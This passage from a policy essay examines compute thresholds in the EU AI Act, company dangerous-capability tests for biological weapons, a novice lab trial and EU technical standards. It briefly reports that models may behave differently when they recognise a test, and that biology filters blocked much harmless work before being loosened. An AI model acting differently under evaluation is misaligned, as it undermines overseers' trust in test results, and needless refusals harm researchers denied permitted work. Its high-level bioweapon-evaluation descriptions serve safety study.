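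The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The European Union's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) observes that only one of the annex's criteria concerns compute.

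*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using this power on ESM3, a model that designs proteins. Training ESM3 took 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, but the Commission may also consider a model's types of input and output, and ESM3's are specialised. However, the power applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines exclude chess programs and weather models of the same size because they can do only a narrow set of tasks, and could well exclude a protein model for the same reason. In that case, the Commission could not designate ESM3, however dangerous its proteins might be.

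Both procedures weaken the false-precision objection to the EU threshold, because a law that lets the developer and the regulator dispute the number doesn't treat it as the harm itself. How much they weaken it depends on whether the Commission uses them. The objection applies more strongly to SB 53, which has no comparable way to cover a single dangerous model below 10^26 operations.

### How well compute tracks risk

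The EU presumption relies on two inferences, from compute to capability and from capability to risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* treats these as separate legal questions and argues that a model with high-impact capabilities should also have to meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised both inferences in a 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Training compute also leaves out the ways people find to get more from a model after it is trained.

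The first inference has some support. Epoch AI has tried to estimate models' training compute from their benchmark scores alone. Where the true figure was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to tell a 10^23 FLOP model from a 10^25 FLOP one, but much too rough to tell whether a model near a legal threshold is above or below it. For example, the estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but its training took only 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

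Better training methods have widened such gaps. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 the company released R1, built on V3, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in DeepSeek's own tests. Epoch AI believes o1 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, though it cannot give a figure. If that is right, two models with similar abilities fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

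Computation at the time of use is even harder to cover with a training-compute threshold. Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 work through a problem at length before they answer, and a user can often get a better answer by paying for more of this computation, which does not count toward the training total. Ansari compares the EU, American and British approaches and finds that none attaches a duty to computation at the time of use. Ansari also suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training FLOP may need only 10^24 with enough extra computation per answer. These figures are illustrative, and a hundredfold saving is unlikely to apply to every kind of task.

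Better evidence that the relationship has shifted comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Some of the difference may come from the extra training that teaches a model to reason, which counts towards the threshold. Even so, Epoch AI stopped using benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because the old relationship might not hold for them.

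Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability for the leading models. But most defenders of thresholds need only a correlation between the two, which is enough to make compute a reasonable guide to which models to look at first.

There is much less evidence for the second inference, from capability to risk. Benchmarks mostly measure useful skills, and the harm a model does also depends on who uses it, for what, and with what safeguards. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) question whether training compute is a sufficient or even necessary criterion for estimating risk. They expect compute to become a worse criterion as developers build specialised small models and train small models on the output of large ones, and they ask the EU's AI Office to reconsider the role of compute. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's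 supporters, though the paper says neither is responsible for its contents.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the standard defence in a 2024 paper on compute thresholds as a regulatory tool. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy but argue that it is the best one available for choosing which models deserve a closer look. A developer knows the figure before release, and usually before training. It takes little effort to calculate, and outsiders can in principle verify it. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only to trigger tests and risk assessments, and would base decisions about a model's safeguards on the results.

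Compute thresholds work much like age thresholds in cancer screening. A health service may invite everyone over fifty for a scan, although age is a weak guide to whether a particular person is ill. The service already has people's ages on file, and those who qualify are offered a test, not an operation. A doctor can still refer a younger patient with symptoms, much as the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold.

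Later writers have made similar arguments for compute thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes that governments be able to pause AI development, calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" and cites its objectivity and the early intervention it allows. It argues against using capability tests as the main trigger because no set of tests can cover every risk. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs are easier to detect than a new algorithm or data set because they need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. Even in *Beyond Training*, Ansari considers thresholds useful for picking out models for attention, but insists that other rules must cover what happens after training.

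This reply deals well with the complaint that compute is imprecise. A false positive means some extra testing and paperwork for the developer, which is a burden for a small company but does not take the model off the market. False negatives are more troubling, because a dangerous model that the filter misses never reaches the next stage. In the EU, designation can catch such a model only if somebody notices it. A developer can also deliberately keep a model below a threshold, and a compute count alone would not reveal that this was deliberate.

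Training compute is easy to check only in some cases today. Ansari's hardware paper finds that the EU, American and British arrangements all relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Cloud companies keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long, so a regulator could ask for those as evidence, but a company that trains in its own data centre has no outside supplier keeping such records. Since August 2026 the Commission has had legal powers to investigate, which makes a false report riskier for the developer, but inspectors would still need to know which training runs to ask about.

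### The theory of risk behind the number

Gupta and Reddie argue that compute thresholds "operationalize a theory of what risk is", in which danger comes mainly from a few very large models. Officials therefore look for danger in data centres and chip shipments, and give less attention to intentions, military doctrine and the setting in which people use a system, which are harder to count. Measuring compute more accurately would not resolve this objection.

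Their examples come from American security policy. Ukraine's forces use modest hardware to run models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. Zhousidun, a data set of Chinese origin, is designed to train software to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. No plausible compute threshold would cover either case. But these cases are weak evidence against the EU threshold, because the AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes and its systemic-risk rules concern general-purpose models.

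Gupta and Reddie also argue that the choice of measure affects who has influence. When oversight depends on equipment that a handful of companies own, those companies help determine what evidence exists and which risks seem serious. They describe how the debate over American chip exports shifted from weapons to industrial advantage. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that limited exports of chips and models by country. Within four months a new administration said it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and harm to diplomacy. In December 2025 it approved sales of advanced chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie say that because nobody had defined the harm, officials could relax the rules without showing that the harm had become less likely.

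A clear definition of weaponisation might have made the reversal more embarrassing, but it probably wouldn't have prevented it, since a new government can abandon a well-defined rule too. The point about influence also seems to apply more to capability tests than to compute. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to examine the model at all, while compute leaves traces in chip sales and electricity use.

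The part of the argument about who bears the cost of compliance is more persuasive. Gupta and Reddie note that large firms can absorb this cost more easily than small laboratories and public-interest researchers. A high threshold exempts most small developers, but lowering it subjects more of them to rules designed for much larger companies. Choosing a threshold is therefore partly a choice about who pays, and the debate over the EU figure has been as much about this as about risk.

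### The dispute over the EU figure

In its last full list, published in mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. The number must be higher now. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the EU threshold.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law without a full legislative procedure. Its *General FAQ* says it must do so when technological developments make this necessary. In mid-2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September.

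In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to changing it. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the following months. Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force in September, and the Commission does not appear to have revised it since.

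Critics who call the threshold outdated may disagree about whether to lower or raise it. If the aim is to catch models that reach a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon, the threshold should fall, because better training methods let developers reach that level with less compute. If the aim is to supervise only the few most advanced models, it should rise as training compute grows. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports the second reading, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. But its definition of systemic risk also refers to effects on health, safety and rights, which do not become less serious when a rival releases a stronger model.

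Ansari's hardware paper cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26, where the American figures were set, and to review it regularly. Epoch AI's 2025 list gives numerical estimates for 25 of its 33 models, and only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 are above 10^26. Under the proposal, the other 23 would no longer face an automatic presumption. They include two models from the French company Mistral, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25, which helps to explain the French government's position. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which large American companies offered to the public across Europe, are also among the 23.

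The effect of raising the threshold would not last long, because at fivefold growth a year, the training compute of the leading models rises tenfold in about 17 months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. Under the central projection, a threshold raised to 10^26 now would cover roughly as many models as the present threshold did in mid-2025.

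A threshold that moved with the frontier would not need repeated revision. Epoch AI, for example, defines "frontier models" in its database as those that were in the top ten by training compute when they were released. As a legal test, this would suit the Act's comparison with the most advanced models, but a developer planning a training run could not be sure of its duties, because they would depend on how much compute its competitors were secretly using. The Commission could instead publish a schedule of rising thresholds several years ahead. Developers would then know what thresholds to expect, but the Commission would have to be willing to revise the schedule when its forecast of AI progress turned out to be wrong.

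## Dangerous-capability tests as triggers for safeguards

Compute thresholds are a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, largely by testing them for dangerous abilities. Several AI companies have promised to add safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it could help someone do great harm. Biological weapons are a good example to follow in detail because companies and governments rank them among the most serious of these risks, and Anthropic publishes a long account of how it tests its models for this risk.

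### From a feared harm to a safeguard

Testing starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how an AI system might help them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) contains two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers a model that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

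Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives rough magnitudes for the second description: a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, a team that might have millions of dollars, and experts who might number in the hundreds. Anthropic had to choose each of these, and different choices would have moved the threshold. A new poison that could kill ten thousand people would presumably fall short of CB-2.

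The fear has some basis. Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

Testers cannot build a weapon to see whether the model helps, so they use stand-in tasks. For CB-1, Anthropic gives its models virology questions with images, long planning exercises about acquiring a virus, and a test of whether they can design DNA that gets past sellers' checks. For CB-2, it asks them to predict how well unfamiliar RNA sequences will work, design better ones, and predict whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble.

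Human experts in biological and chemical defence also try to develop attack scenarios with the model's help. In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Anthropic has to assume that protecting a crop takes skills similar to those needed to attack people. It no longer trusts one of its proxy tests, the DNA test, and plans to drop it because a design can pass the automatic grader without being able to work in a living cell.

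A low score may mean only that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on dangerous tasks, so most of the human exercises used an earlier version without that training. Scores also depend on the time and material the model is given. In the RNA test, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when the testers gave it 24 hours of computing time instead of the usual two, along with eight reports on earlier attempts by another model. Nobody knows how much more a determined user might get from it in several months. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its work on misaligned models.

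Scoring the human exercises requires expert opinion. Reviewers rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer). Two chemists found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0. The biologists' median score was 2.

The automated tests produce firmer numbers, and for each one Anthropic has chosen a mark above which it considers the result notable.

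| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| DNA designs that evade checks | All 10 viruses, by at least one method | 1 of 10 |
| RNA prediction and design | Above three-quarters of 57 human participants | Reached |
| Predicting virus shells | Better than a standard protein model | Reached |

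A model can reach these marks without crossing the threshold. Mythos 5.1 reached both of the notable results for new weapons in the last two rows, and Anthropic still concluded that it had not crossed CB-2. The company calls such tests "necessary but insufficient". They can show that a weak model is far from the threshold, but once models routinely pass them, the decision depends on the experts. In this case the experts reported few original ideas, poor strategic judgment, and errors that only a specialist would catch. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, also notes this dependence on tests run by people. Such tests are slow and expensive, and outsiders cannot easily repeat them.

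The last step is to choose safeguards. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1, though it admits that it is hard to be sure. It therefore uses filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, protects the model against theft, and rewards people who find ways around the filters. It also restricted access to some biology research that could be used for harm, which its own reading of the threshold did not require, because it had judged the model to be below CB-2.

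### Company promises and the law

These frameworks began as voluntary promises. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Governments then started to require them, and Anthropic (2026) gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models as examples.

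SB 53 requires the largest developers to write and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The EU code asks signatories to define risk levels by what a model can do, test for them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing the model. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for both regimes, with tiers that correspond to its voluntary thresholds, so a decision about CB-2 also has legal consequences.

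The immature-mandate objection is weaker here than it was against text watermarks, because neither California nor the EU code prescribes a particular biology test. A developer can replace a test that stops working, as Anthropic is doing with its DNA test, but the developer also designs the test, runs it on its own model and scores the results.

According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the Commission's AI Office told signatories at a July meeting that information about how people use a model complements testing before release. Such information might reveal a misuse that no tester had imagined, though only after the model was already available.

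### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work by putting 153 people from the Boston area in a laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, in this case a harmless one, from its genetic sequence.

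The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. Everyone had already received four hours of training in using AI. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

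The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The table gives the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, so a figure above 1 means the AI group succeeded more often.

| | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
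| All three central tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three central tasks, estimated from all five | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first row is compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The interval is wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The last two rows come from an analysis the researchers added afterwards to make better use of the data. This analysis suggests that an effect much above 2.6-fold on a typical task is unlikely.

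The AI group showed more benefit on smaller steps. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group. The difference just missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into a finished product. However, the task was easier than a real attempt because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

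A much larger trial would narrow the interval but would not settle whether a model had crossed CB-1, because the definition refers to helping people "significantly" and gives no figure. Even if AI made a novice exactly 1.4 times as likely to succeed, readers could disagree about whether that was significant. The importance of a 40% increase also depends on how many people are trying.

### High scores and failed experiments

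By the time of the trial, leading models were outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, and Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores. High scores did not lead to finished experiments. One reason may be that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice doesn't know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants in the AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

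Some laboratory skills are also hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

This is a problem of construct validity. The virology questions may measure knowledge well but be a poor guide to how much a model would help a beginner. Bean and colleagues found that many benchmarks come without evidence of construct validity, and the laboratory trial suggests what may go wrong when it is not checked.

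A benchmark's results can also depend on how its questions are worded. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) reports that an early Google model gave divergent answers about family depending on whether the prompt used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Johnson concludes that benchmarks partly create what they appear to record, and prefers a range of results to a single score. The example involves a 2022 model and questions about values, which have no correct answers. Wording probably matters less for virology questions, which do have correct answers, but testers cannot tell how much it matters if they try only one wording.

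Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own tests when it revised its scaling policy in February 2026. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it can't argue strongly from those results that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and writes that the science of evaluation is not developed enough to give "dispositive answers". It also supported a long laboratory trial, but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Hong and colleagues' trial has the same weakness, because it began with the models of June 2025 and Anthropic alone has released several generations since.

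### The November 2026 decision on Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released its newest model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

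*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes much of the evidence. Teams used the model for 16 hours on one of two scenarios, the first about viruses that infect bacteria and the second about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second thought they could not have finished in time without the model.

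Against this, no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team that already had expertise in these viruses. Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing only loosely relevant research or overestimating how new a small variation was.

CB-2 is about replacing rare experts, so on this evidence it seems reasonable to conclude that a model falls short of it if it saves a team two or three weeks but leaves the team with an unworkable plan. The estimates of time saved deserve some caution because they are opinions, not comparisons with teams that worked without the model. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI came to think it less helpful as the weeks went by, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more.

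Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision and thinks it unlikely that such a modest improvement crossed the threshold, but disagrees with the method. Anthropic collects a lot of data, sees that the numbers are somewhat higher than last time, and decides whether they are high enough. Mowshowitz wants to know what number would have been high enough, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance", meaning the day when a model's abilities jump.

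The method could miss a jump in two ways. If each model is only slightly better than the last, the company may never see a natural place to stop. And as Mowshowitz points out, someone may find a way around the models' current weaknesses. That could happen months after release, with no new model to test. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 lend the second possibility some support, since better prompts and software partly reduced the model's failures. But the shortage of original ideas remained despite persistent effort, which is some reassurance that this weakness was in the model and not in how people used it.

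Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, which for now rules out the obvious remedy of announcing the deciding score in advance. Its revised policy instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is low. This is more honest than a precise cut-off that nobody could justify, and it largely answers the false-precision objection, at least for people who read the documents. Readers of a news report that a model "did not cross the threshold" could still mistake that for a measurement.

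### Who decided how much risk is acceptable

The displacement objection is harder to answer. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. According to the August risk report, the company had updated its definition of the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. None of these steps gives a say to people outside the company who would live with the consequences.

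Even with perfect tests, someone would have to decide how much risk to accept, which is a choice about values. Anthropic describes the risk that remains under CB-1, after its safeguards, as "low, but still not negligible", and releases its models anyway because it thinks the benefits are greater. Public bodies make comparable choices. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a one-in-10,000 annual risk of death as roughly the most that members of the public should have to tolerate from an industrial hazard. A capability test could not show whether a model met such a limit, because it produces a score, not a probability of death.

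The safeguards also burden users, and the company decides which ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85%, because the filters had been stopping so much harmless work. It kept the blocks on virology and toxicology. A toxicologist at a small university may therefore need Anthropic's approval to use the model for ordinary research, while most other biologists do not.

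Competition complicates the decision further. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The 2026 revision separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, on the grounds that a careful developer who pauses may let a careless one take the lead. The board and the Trust must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on a comparison with rivals. According to Uuk, the AI Office told companies in July that they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence, which limits a choice they had been making alone.

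The objection is correct that companies make these decisions, but much of the responsibility for that belongs to governments. No legislature was already making them when Anthropic began to. California's lawmakers could have defined an unacceptable level of biological capability, or created an agency to do so, but they instead asked each company for its own definition. Anthropic itself thinks that outside bodies should eventually decide which safety arguments are good enough.

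### Holding a company to its word

Defenders of thresholds can reply that a published promise, even one written by the company, gives outsiders something to check. Some evidence suggests that such promises affect companies' behaviour. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters for chemical and biological content, which it deployed in May 2025. This is the company's own account, and commercial or legal worries might have led it to do the same.

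The dispute over another threshold in the same policy is a better example. Anthropic regards AI research as dangerously automated if, among other possibilities, AI doubles the pace of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps by as much as 3. Mowshowitz cited this estimate in objecting to the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's definition has further conditions, so the estimate does not prove the company wrong. But outsiders could have this argument only because the policy contains a number, and they have much less basis for disputing decisions about CB-2.

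A company can also change its promise. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Each comes with a list of changes, so the public can see when a commitment has become weaker. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its current framework but does not stop it from writing a less demanding one.

Outsiders also need access to the evidence, some of which Anthropic removes from its public reports for reasons including trade secrets and public safety. The policy guarantees a full external review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, so a model that crossed only CB-2 would not require one. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret, but they can publish their disagreements and their opinion of the redactions.

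Outsiders also test some models directly. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself but also used outside evaluators. It says their input contributes to its decisions about risk and release. The findings of one evaluator, METR, were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low.

Some redactions in biology are justified, because a detailed account of what a model got right could help someone make a weapon. The timing of reviews is more of a concern. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a risk report, but the report covers models already on the market, so a warning may come too late to affect the decision to release them.

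The comparison with bank examiners is also imperfect because an examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, and METR has no such authority. If METR concluded that a model had crossed CB-2 and Anthropic disagreed, METR could publish its reasons, but only a government could compel the company to act. That government would have to enforce a threshold that doesn't specify a test or a score.

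## European technical standards for high-risk AI

Under the EU AI Act, companies that sell AI for uses such as marking exams, assessing benefit claims or ranking emergency calls will have to keep its risks to an acceptable level. The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. The EU planned to provide the detail in technical standards, but these were so late that lawmakers postponed the companies' duties.

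### From the Act to a presumption of compliance

Other duties for high-risk systems are just as open-ended. A system needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its provider must examine the data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or rights. According to *Making digital regulation work* (2025), this wording is deliberately abstract, and lawmakers gave standards a key role because companies would find the wording hard to apply without them. The EU has regulated products such as toys this way since 1985, setting essential requirements in law and leaving technical details to standards.

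In February 2026 the European Commission described the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A harmonised standard goes through five stages:

1. The Commission requests it from the European standards organisations. The first AI request went to two of them, CEN and CENELEC, in 2023, before the Act had passed. A new request replaced it in 2025.
2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, writes a draft. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Seven Commission officials have places as observers, without a vote.
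3. The draft goes out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry, and the national standards bodies then hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
5. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the duties the standard covers.

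Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a blog on AI standards, points out that showing compliance any other way is more complicated and expensive. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider assesses its own system before sale, without an outside inspector. The standard may therefore be the only detailed version of the legal duty that anyone applies before the system is in use.

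### One duty, from the Act to a draft

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to manage risk so that whatever remains after their safeguards is "judged to be acceptable", but it does not identify who makes that judgment. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, May 2026) assigns that judgment to the provider. Providers must set "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It treats risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm.

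Suppose a company sells software that ranks emergency calls, and a city receives 2,000 calls a year about cardiac arrests. The software ranks 100 of them too low, an error rate of 5%. But 200 of the calls come from people who speak the local language poorly, and it gets 28 of those wrong (14%), compared with 72 of the other 1,800 (4%). To follow the draft, the company would have to make several decisions about how much harm is acceptable, and to whom:

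1. **Which harms count.** A late ambulance for a cardiac arrest clearly does. The company also has to decide whether to count the extra wait for a patient with a broken hip when the software moves somebody else up the queue.
2. **How to compare them.** Somebody has to decide how many long waits with a broken hip are as bad as one cardiac arrest that the ambulance reaches too late.
3. **Where to set the limit, and for whom.** A limit of 5% on average would let this software pass. The same limit applied to each language group would not.
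4. **When to stop reducing a risk.** More cautious software would miss fewer cardiac arrests but send more ambulances to false alarms, so other patients would wait longer.
5. **Whether the total is acceptable.** The draft has a separate step for the overall risk that remains, which means weighing harms to different people in a single judgment.
6. **What would reopen the question.** After the sale, the company has to collect information about the system in use and decide which findings call for action.

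One annex of the draft discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights, and another covers the evidence behind those criteria, but both are "informative", meaning that they give guidance and impose no requirements. Providers must, however, take account of the state of the art, which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice, not the latest research. This requirement should discourage a company from accepting an error rate that its competitors improved on long ago, but it would not help much if the whole industry's software did badly with foreign accents.

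It is reasonable to leave the level to the provider, because no single limit could suit both exam marking and ambulances. Medical device makers already work this way under ISO 14971, an international standard from which the draft takes some of its vocabulary. But an outside body checks their work for all except the lowest-risk devices, while the provider of the ambulance software would check its own.

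As a result, two companies could set different limits for the same use, both follow the standard, and both be presumed to comply. An inspector could confirm that each company had set criteria and met them, but could not use the standard to judge whether the criteria were good enough.

The Commission may not accept a standard that lets each provider choose its own limit, because its checklist for reviewing standards calls for requirements clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that others can reproduce. But if JTC 21 wrote the limit into the standard, a committee of technical experts would be deciding how many late ambulances a city should tolerate.

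### The lawyers' objection

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius identified this problem in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), which argued that under the Commission's first proposal, much of the real rule-making would take place in standardisation. Companies would have strong reasons to follow the standards, but private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights would write them, and the European Parliament would have no binding veto. This is the displacement objection applied to a legal institution, because voters who can remove a legislator for a bad choice about risk have no comparable power over a standards committee.

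The European Commission agrees with part of the description. It calls standard-setting private, "market driven and consensus-based", and says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the law's requirements, but it can refuse to publish the reference. The Parliament or a member state can also lodge a formal objection after publication, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. A formal objection is weaker than a veto, but it lets elected bodies force a public authority to review the standard.

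The Commission has already used its influence over the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, because "risk" meant something different in the standard than in the Act. The difference is probably about who bears the risk. A company managing risks to itself worries about lawsuits and lost customers, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to the people the system affects, and the new risk-management draft explicitly excludes risks to organisations. The Commission recognised that the choice of standard was not a technical one, though an engineer might have seen it that way.

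Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were worried about a standards body making value judgments. JTC 21's draft instead leaves the judgment about acceptable risk to the provider, which has a commercial interest in the answer and is even further from public control.

In 2024 another group of legal scholars and philosophers, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, proposed a different division of labour, in which standards would require providers to test their systems and disclose the results, and people closer to those affected would make the ethical decisions. In the ambulance example, the city would see the 14% figure before it bought the software, and its council could refuse. The Act already partly does this by requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The proposal would not help where the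 buyer's interests also conflict with those of the people affected, as they might when a bank buys software to assess loan applicants.

### Who sits on JTC 21

Published evidence about the committee's membership is poor. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, reported that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. The group later complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work.

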